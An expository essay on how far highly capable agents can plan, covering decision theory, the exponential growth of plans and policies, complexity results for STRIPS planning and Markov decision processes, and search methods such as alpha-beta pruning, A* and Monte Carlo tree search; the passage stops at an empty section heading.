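# Limits of planning under combinatorial complexity and uncertainty for highly capable agents

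## What planning requires of an agent

*Planning and decision theory* (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990) defines planning as formulating and choosing a sequence of actions that will probably achieve a desirable outcome, and counts it among the basic components of intelligent behaviour. In the literature, an agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Every agent that plans faces two obstacles. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the problem, so examining them all soon becomes impossible. Forecasts of many systems also lose accuracy quickly as they reach further ahead.

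### The basic terms

Suppose a relief agency has one lorry at a depot and must take medicine to three towns in winter, when snow may close some of the roads. *Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006), a textbook covering robotics, control theory and artificial intelligence, provides the standard vocabulary for such a problem. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment: where the lorry is, what it carries, which towns have their medicine and which roads are open. An *action*, such as driving to the next junction or unloading a crate, changes the state. An *outcome* is the result of the agent's actions combined with events outside its control. The *goal* is a state, or any of a set of states, that the agent is trying to reach, here any state in which all three towns have their medicine.

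LaValle distinguishes feasible solutions, which reach the goal however slowly, from optimal ones, which also do best on some measure such as hours driven. For most of the problems in his book, finding a feasible solution is already hard, and finding an optimal one is considerably harder.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, such as visiting certain towns in a set order by set roads. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every situation that may arise, so later actions depend on what the agent observes on the way. (LaValle uses "plan" for both.) An agent acts *open-loop* if it carries out its actions without looking at the results, and *closed-loop* if it adjusts its actions in response to them. The *planning horizon* is how far ahead, in steps or time, the agent looks when it chooses an action. A dispatcher with a horizon of one delivery may send the lorry to the nearest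 town first and then find that it lacks the fuel to reach the other two.

The last term comes from decision theory. Thoma's *Decision Theory*, an introduction for philosophers, represents a choice as a grid with a row for each action, a column for each condition outside the agent's control, and an outcome in each cell. (Decision theorists also call these conditions "states", a narrower use of the word than LaValle's.) For example, if the driver is going only to the farthest town, the choice is between the road over the pass, which takes two hours, and the valley road, which takes four. The pass has a 70% chance of being open, but the driver can't see whether it is open until reaching its foot, an hour from the depot. If it is closed, the driver has to go back through the depot to take the valley road.

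| The dispatcher's order | Pass open (70%) | Pass closed (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan: take the valley road | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Plan: take the pass | 2 hours | never arrives | none |
| Policy: try the pass, turn back if it is closed | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3.2 hours |

The last figure, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6, is an *expected value*, an average found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Thoma writes the expected utility of an action A as EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(O), where p(S) is the probability of each condition S, O is the outcome of A under S, and u(O), the utility, is a number for how good that outcome is. Hours are only a stand-in for utility. If the medicine spoils after five hours, arriving in time should have a utility of 1 and anything else a utility of 0. The valley road then has an expected utility of 1 and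 the policy only 0.7, although the policy is faster on average.

### The four parts of planning

The dispatcher has to list candidate plans, forecast what each would lead to, compare the forecasts, then act and make corrections. Any of these four steps can go wrong even when the other three go well.

The list of options may leave out the best one, as when a railway still runs to the farthest town but nobody at the depot thinks of it. The list may also be too long to work through. Three towns can be visited in six different orders and ten towns in 3,628,800, without counting the choice of roads between them. LaValle notes that in most applications the set of possible states is far too large to write down, so planning programs store rules for generating states and produce them only as needed.

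An agent's forecasts go wrong when its model of the world is wrong. The 70% chance of an open pass, for example, might come from records of mild winters. The policy is faster on average than the valley road only if the chance of an open pass is above 50%. If the true chance is 40%, the policy takes 4.4 hours on average, and a dispatcher who trusts the old records loses an average of 24 minutes a trip even though the arithmetic is correct.

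Comparison fails when the agent ranks outcomes on the wrong scale, as when a dispatcher minimises average hours for medicine that spoils. It can also fail when the outcomes are described in too little detail. The grid above omits fuel, the driver's tiredness and the two other towns. Thoma reports that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory made such grids standard, wanted outcomes to include everything that might matter to the agent. He called a decision problem described this fully a "grand world" problem. Real agents solve "small world" problems, which are coarser versions of it. The philosopher James Joyce holds that relying on the coarse version is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to think the full version would give the same answer. Thoma raises a looser standard, on which an agent may reasonably settle for a somewhat different answer because working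 out the full one takes too much effort. That seems closer to how any dispatcher works, and it assumes that the capacity to deliberate is limited. Thoma also allows that maximising expected utility could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad procedure for making them, if agents calculate badly and do better with simple rules.

To correct its course while acting, an agent needs an observation, an alternative and time to take it. A driver who learns at the foot of a pass that it is closed, with only an hour of fuel left, has the observation but cannot act on it. Sometimes the observation is poor. LaValle distinguishes uncertainty about future states from uncertainty about the current one. A driver in fog who has lost count of the junctions is uncertain about the current state. Because the driver's true position is unavailable, a policy has to base each action on everything seen so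 far.

### Three sources of difficulty

When a delivery fails, people tend to say that the agency could not have known, or that it did not think hard enough. These are different explanations, and the first obscures a third.

When a tour must visit forty towns, the map is complete and every road is certain to be open, the only difficulty is a lack of computing power. The map and travel times already determine which tour is shortest, so the planner doesn't need to gather or wait for more information. Finding that tour just takes too much computation.

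When a planner lacks information, the missing fact exists and somebody may know it. For example, a shopkeeper at the foot of the pass can see whether the road is open. If the dispatcher phones the shopkeeper before the lorry leaves, the lorry can take the 2-hour pass when it is open, which is 70% of the time, and the 4-hour valley road otherwise. The trip then averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6 hours. The call saves 36 minutes on average, which the dispatcher could not save by thinking longer.

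*Shortest paths without a map* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1991) compares the distance a traveller covers while discovering the map with the shortest route for someone who had the map from the start. In the simplest case, a village lies on a straight road, in an unknown direction and at an unknown distance. A good rule is to try one kilometre one way, come back, try two the other way, come back, and keep doubling. In the worst case, the village lies just past a turning point. If it is a little over 8 kilometres away, the traveller may have gone out and back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 kilometres, 62 in all, before covering the last 8, for a total of about 70. In the worst case, the ratio of this distance to the direct route approaches nine as the distances grow, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis cite Baeza-Yates and colleagues for the proof that no fixed rule guarantees a lower ratio. They then show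 that nine is also the best possible ratio on maps that the traveller discovers stage by stage, with at most two junctions at each stage.

A plain of long thin walls is worse, because no strategy for crossing it can guarantee that the ratio of distance travelled to the length of the best route stays below any fixed number. Each time the traveller rounds a wall, another may stand in the way, so the wasted distance can grow faster than the length of the best route. Neither proof assumes anything about how fast the traveller thinks, so an agent with unlimited computing power and no map faces the same ratios.

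The two shortages can also occur in one problem. In what Papadimitriou and Yannakakis call the Canadian Traveller's Problem, the driver has a map but, like the relief agency, doesn't know which roads are closed. The driver can tell whether a road is closed only on reaching a junction next to it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that finding a policy with a guaranteed ratio to the shortest open route is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for any of these problems. Even when the probability of each closure is known, finding the policy with the best average ratio is intractable. A dispatcher may therefore lack the computing power to find the best way of coping with unknown road closures. Both results concern the worst maps. *Route Planning under Uncertainty*, a later paper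 on the same problem, gives efficient exact methods for some simpler ones, including maps made of separate routes from start to destination where each road has one of two possible costs. The choice between the pass and the valley is of that kind, so a few lines of arithmetic were enough to solve it.

Some uncertainty remains even after every feasible measurement. If the delivery is two months away, calling the shopkeeper cannot establish whether snow will lie on the pass that afternoon. That depends on disturbances in the air that are now too small for any instrument to record but will have grown large by then. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay from the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in such systems. Better instruments and theory can reduce some of it and so extend reliable prediction a little, but other parts,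 such as atomic-scale uncertainty, cannot be reduced at all. In a pinball calculation that AI Impacts published, an uncertainty the size of an atom in the ball's position grows to the size of the disks within 12 bounces. The statistics of such systems are often still predictable. Nobody can say whether the pass will be closed on a given day two months from now, but a dispatcher with good records can say that it is closed on about three winter days in ten, which is the only forecast the policy in the table needed.

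Greater intelligence helps with some of these difficulties more than others. It helps most directly with a shortage of computing power, through faster machines and better methods, though how much it helps depends on how fast the problem grows. It helps only indirectly with missing information. A clever dispatcher may think to call a shopkeeper to ask about a pass, or infer from the absence of oncoming traffic that the pass is shut, but somebody still has to make the call or watch the road. When events are irreducibly unpredictable, intelligence cannot recover the lost detail, but it can find statistical patterns that others missed and plans that do not depend on the detail. In practice it is often unclear whether a surprise was impossible to measure in advance or simply went unmeasured, and much of the disagreement about very intelligent agents concerns such cases.

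### Predicting and steering

An agent can often bring about a result without being able to predict how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict with confidence that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict a single turn. He can also expect Garry Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster without being able to guess any of Kasparov's moves. He needs to know the goal and that the driver or player is competent enough to reach it.

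A reader objected in a LessWrong rerun of the essay that the share of heads in a long run of fair coin tosses is also predictable when no single toss is, yet coins do not steer. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what it means for a physical process to optimise, separates the two cases with a test of whether a system still moves towards a small set of target states after someone disturbs it. Builders will replace a wall that someone takes down overnight from a half-built house, but moving one billiard ball during a game makes the balls come to rest somewhere else entirely. By this test the friend is steering, because a closed street changes the route but not the destination. Nothing restores the balance of heads and tails if someone turns over all the coins that landed tails, so the coins are not steering.

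In the lorry example, steering means trying the pass and turning back if it is closed. The dispatcher can be sure the medicine will arrive without knowing which route it will take. However, the journey takes six hours when the pass is closed, and the policy fails if snow closes the valley road as well. Steering also still requires some forecasting, since the dispatcher needed a rough probability to prefer the policy to the valley road, and the friend needed to know the city.

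*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also defines intelligence in terms of prediction and steering. Good predictors with the same information converge on similar forecasts because there is one reality to check them against, but good steerers need not converge, since each may have a different destination. The supplement concedes that the two abilities are entangled in practice, since a physicist who wants better predictions must plan and carry out experiments. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to using one word for both, because an economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering requires feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting on the world, none of which follows from good prediction. Whichever definition one prefers,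 the objection is useful for studying planning because it means that evidence about how far ahead an agent can predict does not settle how much it can bring about, or vice versa.

### Highly capable agents

Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that must still obey physical law. The definition is deliberately extreme, because whatever limits such a thing also limits anything less intelligent. That includes a *highly capable agent*, which has much more computing power, knowledge or reasoning skill than any human but must obey the same physical law. Further argument is needed to show that the failures of human planners or present-day programs would also apply to a highly capable agent.

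How much better than people such an agent could plan depends on *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small because people already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because the task is so hard that no agent could do it well. Views on how much headroom planning has differ widely. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, claims that superintelligent machines would plan little better than people do.

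How far ahead can a highly capable agent usefully plan when there are more possible plans than it can examine and many events it cannot forecast? Which of these limits would more computing power, knowledge or skill overcome, and which would any agent have to work around?

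## How the number of possible plans grows, and what has been proved about finding a good one

### Counting plans and policies

Suppose the relief agency now plans a whole ten-week season. Each Monday it chooses one of ten actions, such as restocking a particular town or repairing the lorry. There are 100 possible plans for the first two weeks, and each further week multiplies the number by ten. In general, an agent with b options at each of d steps has b^d possible plans. The number b is called the *branching factor*, and it is an average when the number of options varies from step to step. With b = 10 and d = 10, the agency has 10^10 plans, or ten billion. A computer that assessed a billion plans a second would take ten seconds to assess them all.

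That assumes the agency knows what each action will do. Suppose instead that each action has five possible outcomes. A restocking run, for example, might arrive on time, arrive late, turn back, lose part of its load or break down. Each week can then go in 10 × 5 = 50 ways, and ten weeks in 50^10, or about 10^17. Each of these is a *history*, a record of what the agency did and what happened. The same computer would take about three years to go through them all.

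Policies are far more numerous still, because a policy has to name an action for every situation the agency may meet. In the first week there is one choice to make. In the second week there are five, one for each outcome of the first action (the policy itself fixes that action, so only the outcome varies). The third week needs 25 choices, and the tenth needs 5^9 = 1,953,125. The total number of decision points is

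1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5^9 = (5^10 − 1) / 4 = 2,441,406.

With ten options at each point, there are 10^2,441,406 policies. Printing that number in full would take over 800 pages at 3,000 digits a page.

For b actions, k outcomes and d steps, the number of policies is b^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1)), so the number of steps is in the exponent of an exponent. Uncertainty enlarges the problem much more than length does because each extra step adds only one choice to a plan, but adds one to a policy for every sequence of events that might come before that step, and the number of those sequences grows exponentially. An eleventh week multiplies the number of plans by ten and the number of policies by 10^9,765,625. Without uncertainty, the agency would have to plan nearly 47,000 years of Mondays to have as many possible plans as it has ten-week policies.

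However, finding the best policy takes less work than the number of policies suggests, because an agent doesn't have to compare whole policies. It can start with the last week, find the best action in each situation that might arise, then use those results to do the same for the week before, and so on back to the start. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed this method, *dynamic programming*, in the 1950s. The amount of computation depends on the number of distinct situations, and many histories lead to the same situation. If the agency needs to tell only a thousand situations apart, ten weeks take 1,000 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 500,000 small calculations.

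A thousand situations is an optimistic estimate. Thirty roads that may each be open or closed already give 2^30 combinations, over a billion, and each additional road doubles the number. Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality" because each further fact about the situation adds a dimension to the space of situations. Dynamic programming therefore avoids work that grows exponentially with the number of steps, but its work still grows exponentially with the number of facts that matter.

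### How far exhaustive search reaches

An agent that can examine N sequences of actions can look d steps ahead, where b^d = N. Taking logarithms gives

d = log N / log b.

The depth of an exhaustive search grows only with the logarithm of the computation. Multiplying the computation by a million adds the same few steps however much the agent had to begin with. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves on average, so a million times more computation adds log(1,000,000) / log(35), or about 4 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn).

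The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. Even on the very generous assumption that each operation could examine a complete line of play, a chess search using all of them would reach 78 half-moves, or 39 moves by each side, which is roughly the length of one ordinary game.

| Options at each step | Steps gained from a million times more computation | Steps reached with 10^120 operations |
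|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 399 |
| 10 (the relief agency) | 6 | 120 |
| 35 (chess) | 3.9 | 78 |
| 250 (the board game Go) | 2.5 | 50 |

The formula also shows that reducing the branching factor, b, lets a planner look further ahead with the same amount of computation. A chess player who could safely ignore all but six of the 35 moves would see about twice as far. Without ignoring any moves, the player would have to square the amount of computation to double the depth. Practical planning methods therefore focus mostly on reducing the branching factor.

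Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves before somebody resigns, which gives (10^3)^40 = 10^120 lines of play. (The match with Lloyd's figure is a coincidence.) He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That greatly understates the time, which works out to about 10^106 years.

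Shannon also considered a dictionary that would list the right move for every position. He estimated that there are roughly 10^43 positions, which is far too many to list. There are still far fewer positions than lines of play, because many different orders of moves can lead to the same position.

Despite both figures, the best move is knowable in principle. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so from every position White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect, who would look at the pieces for a moment before one resigned or they agreed a draw. Such players would know nothing about chess beyond what is in the rule book, and would differ from people only in having done the computation.

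### What the complexity classes mean

A good plan can be easy to find even among a very large number of candidates. The number of routes across a road network also grows exponentially with the network's size, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly, because the shortest route to a town contains the shortest route to each junction along the way. Showing that a planning problem has no such shortcut requires a different kind of argument. These arguments come from complexity theory, the study of how the time or memory that any program would need to solve a problem grows with n, the length of the problem's description.

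The basic distinction is between polynomial growth, such as n^3, and exponential growth, such as 2^n. For n = 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30. With a million times more computation, a method that takes n^3 steps can handle a problem a hundred times as large, but one that takes 2^n steps can handle only about 20 more items.

Theorists sort problems into classes. They usually work with yes-or-no questions, so they replace "What is the best policy?" with "Is there a policy whose expected value is at least K?", which can't be harder than finding the best one. The classes that matter for planning are:

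- **P**: a program can answer the question in polynomial time.
- **NP**: if the answer is yes, there is a short proof of it, such as a plan, that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, but perhaps only after an exponential amount of time.
- **EXP** and **NEXP**: a program can answer in exponential time (EXP), or can check a proof of a yes in exponential time (NEXP). In NEXP, the proof itself may be exponentially long.
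- **Undecidable**: no program answers every instance correctly, however much time and memory it has.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the one before it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that PSPACE is larger than P. Theorists have proved that EXP, and therefore NEXP, contains problems outside P.

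### Planning with complete knowledge

The simplest planning problem in the literature assumes that the agent knows everything, including what each action will do. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, gave its name to a simple language for describing such problems. A planner receives a list of conditions that may be true or false, the conditions that hold at the start, those that must hold at the end, and a list of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can use it, and *postconditions*, which it makes true or false. For example, driving a lorry from the depot to a town requires the lorry to be at the depot, and afterwards the lorry is at the town and no longer at the depot.

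Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. With n conditions there are 2^n possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. One example is a row of switches, all initially off, in which a switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. The settings therefore count up in binary. Turning all the switches on takes 1,023 steps with ten switches and 1,073,741,823 with thirty, or 34 years at one step a second, even though the puzzle's description fits on a page.

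A program can nevertheless settle the question without storing such a plan. To find out whether some plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a halfway point and runs the same check on each half. It stores only one halfway state for each round of halving, or about thirty for a billion steps. This low memory use puts the problem in PSPACE, though the program takes an enormous amount of time because it repeats the same work over and over. For the other half of the proof, Bylander turned each step that a simple computer might take into a STRIPS action. Any computation that fits into a polynomial amount of memory can therefore be written as a planning problem, so a general planner that was always fast would do all such computations fast.

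Bylander then found that most natural restrictions don't make planning easy. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. If actions can only make conditions true and never false, the problem is NP-complete. No plan then needs more steps than there are conditions, but making one condition true may block an action that needs it false, so the planner still has to choose actions carefully. Planning is in P if actions have no preconditions, or if every action changes a single condition and requires only that certain conditions be true.

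A slightly modified form of the "blocks world", a standard exercise in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, fits the last description. The robot can always unstack everything and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. But Bylander cites two proofs that finding the *shortest* way to rearrange the blocks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. Finding a workable plan may thus be easy even when finding the best one is hard. This is not true of every planning problem, because in the unrestricted language even deciding whether a workable plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

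### Planning under uncertainty

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the standard model is a *Markov decision process*. The planner receives a list of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The question is whether some policy earns an expected total reward of at least K.

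Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, compared three versions of the problem that differ in what the agent can observe as it acts. If it always sees the current state, the problem is P-complete. Dynamic programming solves it in polynomial time when the number of steps is finite, and other methods do so when it is infinite. The agent can choose the best action for each state separately, so it doesn't need to compare all 10^2,441,406 policies with one another. Because the problem is P-complete, it most likely has no highly parallel solution, so adding many processors would not drastically reduce the time needed. The same problem without chance does have a highly parallel solution.

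The problem is NP-complete if the agent sees nothing after it starts, and PSPACE-complete if it sees something but not enough to be sure of the state. Planning with some information is harder than planning with none because the answer is larger. An agent that observes nothing needs only a fixed plan, which is short to write down and quick to check. An agent with partial observations needs a policy that gives a response to every sequence of observations it might receive, and there are exponentially many. Its best policy is harder to find, but it can still do at least as well as an agent that observes nothing, since it can ignore what it sees.

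Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that an agent with partial observations most likely cannot act optimally using a polynomial amount of computation and memory as it goes along, even with unlimited time to compute beforehand. The answers it prepared would not fit in a manageable amount of memory.

In the fully observed case, planning takes time polynomial in the number of states, which the planner receives as a complete list. With thirty roads, that list has over a billion entries, while describing the roads one by one takes thirty lines. Relative to the length of that shorter description, the planning time is exponential. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, report that for some very compact descriptions no program can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time, a result that doesn't rely on any unproved assumption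 about P and NP. Even with a full list of states, a polynomial-time method can be slow. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, pointed out that theory guarantees an efficient solution, but that large problems still called for faster practical methods.

*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that planning with partial observations becomes somewhat easier when the search is limited to policies with a short description, since the problem then falls into a class between NP and PSPACE. But calculating the expected reward of even one given small policy remains at least as hard as any problem in NP.

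All of these problems have a fixed number of steps or full observation. Planning becomes harder when an agent has incomplete information and no deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, asked whether a program can take a list of actions with uncertain effects and a threshold, such as 90%, and decide whether any plan, of any length, reaches the goal with a probability above that threshold. They proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

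A program can test all plans of one step, then all plans of two steps, and so on. If a good enough plan exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and there is no general formula for the length at which it could safely stop. A deadline would restore such a limit, and the problem would then be solvable but take a great deal of computation. Removing other limits in planning can have a similar effect. Bylander recounts that David Chapman proved planning undecidable for a richer language than STRIPS, and that Erol and colleagues later traced the result to allowing an infinite number of objects.

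Madani and colleagues extended their proof to partially observed Markov decision processes that run for ever, including those with discounting, where later rewards count for less. The 1999 paper also applied the results to approximate solutions. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), claims the result for approximate solutions only for problems without discounting, probably because discounting limits how far ahead an agent needs to plan. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, all the steps after the hundredth together carry less than a thirty-thousandth of the total weight, so an agent can ignore them and know that the error will be small.

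### Several agents with separate information

Suppose the relief agency buys a second lorry but no radios. The drivers agree on a policy at the depot, but once they set out, each sees only the roads on their own route. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) studies this situation, which also arises in robot football and power grid control. The planner is given the states, the probabilities and a reward that depends on what all the agents do together. Each agent gets its own observations. The problem is to decide whether some combination of policies earns an expected reward of at least K within a fixed number of steps.

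Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete with only two agents, even when there are fewer steps than states. This holds even if the two agents' combined observations would reveal the state completely. Since NEXP is known to contain problems outside P, no polynomial-time method can exist. If NEXP is also larger than EXP, as theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

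The proof starts from a puzzle about covering a huge grid with tiles, where only certain kinds of tile may lie next to each other. Each of two agents receives a randomly chosen square and must name the tile that belongs there, without knowing which square the other has received. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that may not touch for neighbouring squares. They can be sure of never losing points only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid. A short problem description can specify a grid with 10^18 squares, so any program that finds the agents' best policies also solves a puzzle exponentially larger than its description.

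In the lorry example, a single dispatcher can settle each decision point separately. But when each driver follows a separate policy, what the first should do at a closed bridge depends on what the second will do in every situation the second might be in at that moment, and vice versa. The two policies have to be chosen together as wholes, so the number of whole policies exaggerates the work less than it did for one agent.

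The results for planning under uncertainty also differ in how firmly they exclude a fast method:

| Planning problem | Class | Does a polynomial-time method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation, states listed one by one | P-complete | Yes |
| No observation, limited number of steps | NP-complete | Not unless P = NP |
| Partial observation, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | Not unless P = PSPACE |
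| Two agents with separate observations, limited number of steps | NEXP-complete | No |
| Partial or no observation, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | No, and no slower method answers every case either |

### What the theorems leave open

These results all concern worst-case hardness. They show that some instances of a problem need very large resources, but not how common those instances are. They also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't apply to a single problem of fixed size, such as chess on the ordinary board. The argument that nobody can play chess perfectly by exhaustive search rests instead on calculations like Shannon's.

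The forty-town tour illustrates the difference between the worst case and the usual one. It is an instance of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard in general. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity theory implies for machine intelligence, reports that people have found exact solutions to instances with up to 85,900 cities. The number of possible tours of that many cities has more than 386,000 digits. The essay also notes that logistics companies routinely optimise their deliveries, and that planners can translate some planning problems into logical formulas with millions of variables and still solve them. These are successes on particular instances, and people naturally report the ones they managed to solve. But they show that a planner can't determine whether a particular problem is hard just from a huge number of candidate plans or a proof that the general problem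 is NP-hard.

How often an agent meets hard instances depends on where its problems come from. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually faster than its rivals but very slow on certain inputs. Such inputs are rare in ordinary data, but an attacker who can choose the input can bring a system to a halt. Similarly, an opponent in a war or a game may choose positions to defeat a planner, whereas road networks and warehouses are not laid out with that aim. Good average performance on ordinary problems is therefore weaker evidence of how well a planner will do against an opponent.

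Accepting an approximate answer often makes planning much easier. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports a solution within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Closing the remaining gap can take far more computation than everything before it, and few relief agencies would find it worthwhile. But for the undiscounted problems with no deadline that Madani and colleagues studied, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

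Many problems also have structure that a general theorem doesn't account for. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from several piles. The number of possible games grows quickly with the number of matches, but nobody has to search them. Under a rule Shannon gives, a player writes the size of each pile in binary, one below the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, written 01, 10 and 11, each column contains two ones, so the player about to move is in a losing position. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, because its rules are too arbitrary. But he also showed that if players could pass their turn, White would have at least a draw from the start. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and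 Black faces the mirror image of the same position and has no winning move either. The proof doesn't examine any lines of play, but it also doesn't show how to play the rest of the game.

Bylander limited his criticism to planners meant to work on every problem in the language. He accepted methods that solve most instances efficiently, or that give partial or approximate answers. He also remarked that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People plan deliveries, journeys and careers, so either the instances they meet are easier than the worst ones, or they settle for less than the best plan, or both.

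An agent can sometimes also change the problem it has to solve. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which navigate less well than people, so their owners paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor that always show each robot where it is. This changes the robots' planning problem from a partially observed one, which is PSPACE-complete, to a fully observed one, which is in P. Radios would similarly simplify planning for the relief agency's two drivers. If the drivers share everything they see at every step, and together they see everything that matters, one dispatcher can plan for both lorries as though they were a single agent.

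## How planners avoid searching every plan

Warehouse owners can make planning easier by painting lines on the floor, but most planners can't change the problem they are given. They can still skip nearly all of the candidate plans. Every method for doing this relies on some feature of the problem and works badly when that feature is missing.

### Pruning

Suppose White is choosing between two chess moves and has worked out that the first leads to a level game. White then sees that one of Black's 35 replies to the second move wins a rook. White can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 replies. Some of them may be even better for Black, but White already knows that Black can force something worse for White than a level game.

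Programmers call this *alpha-beta search*, after the two numbers the program tracks, which are the best results White and Black can each already guarantee. The program skips only lines that cannot affect the choice, so it finds the same value as a full search.

Alpha-beta pruning saves more work when the program examines strong moves first. To confirm that a move is best, the program must check every reply to it, but one strong reply is enough to reject an alternative. With b moves per position and a search depth of d half-moves, always trying the best move first reduces the number of final positions to evaluate from b^d to about b^(d/2), or exactly 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. For eight half-moves of chess, with about 35 moves per position, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. If the program always tries the worst moves first, it saves nothing. Real programs guess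 at a good order, for example by trying captures early, and their savings fall between these two extremes.

The work still grows exponentially with search depth. At best, pruning doubles the depth a given amount of computation can reach, so a million times more computation adds about eight half-moves in chess instead of four.

An agent without an opponent can prune too. If the relief agency has found a nine-hour tour of its towns, it can drop any partial tour that is bound to take nine hours or more. This method, called *branch and bound*, works well only if the planner can tell early the minimum time the rest of a tour will take.

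### Estimating the distance to the goal

Navigation software can use the straight-line distance to the destination as a guide. The standard method, A* (pronounced "A star"), adds the distance driven so far to the estimated distance remaining, and always extends the partial route with the smallest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest. A perfect estimate leads the search straight to the goal, and an estimate of zero everywhere gives it no guidance. Multiplying the estimate by 1.5, for example, usually makes the search finish sooner, and the resulting route is at most 50% longer than the shortest.

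Most planning problems don't come with a map on which to measure distances, so a general planner has to derive its estimate from the description of the problem, usually by solving an easier version. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) uses Fast Downward, a well-established planner, with settings that combine two such estimates. The "FF" estimate assumes that whatever an action makes true stays true. A lorry that has left the depot still counts as being there, so the estimate leaves out return journeys. The other estimate counts *landmarks*, conditions that every successful plan must make true at some point. With these settings, Fast Downward first looks for any plan that works, then spends the remaining time looking for better ones.

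The row of switches in the previous section shows how badly such an estimate can fail. Turning on one switch turns others off, so thirty switches take over a billion steps. The easier version, in which switches stay on, takes only 30. A planner has no general way of knowing in advance that a simplified version has left out the feature that makes the problem long.

### Learned evaluation and tree search

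In Go, a player has about 250 options at each turn, and programmers never found a good formula for how well a player is doing. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks trained on earlier games to judge positions and suggest moves. It combined these networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which searches promising lines of play much more deeply than others.

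Each round of the search starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. At every step on the way it takes the move with the highest score. In AlphaGo's successors the score is roughly

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the position, P is the probability that the network gave the move beforehand, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. The network then estimates who is winning in the new position, and the program updates Q for every move along the path. Moves that look bad and turn out badly receive hardly any further attention.

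This works as long as the network's initial move probabilities are reasonable. Suppose an opponent has one winning reply, but the network gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and the other replies each score about 0.1 for the opponent. With c = 1 and untried moves starting at Q = 0, the search won't try the winning reply until 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.1, which takes over 10,000 visits to that position. Until then, the search rates the program as comfortably ahead. The search is most likely to miss a winning reply this way in positions unlike any in the training games, and an opponent can deliberately look for such positions.

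### Sampling possible futures

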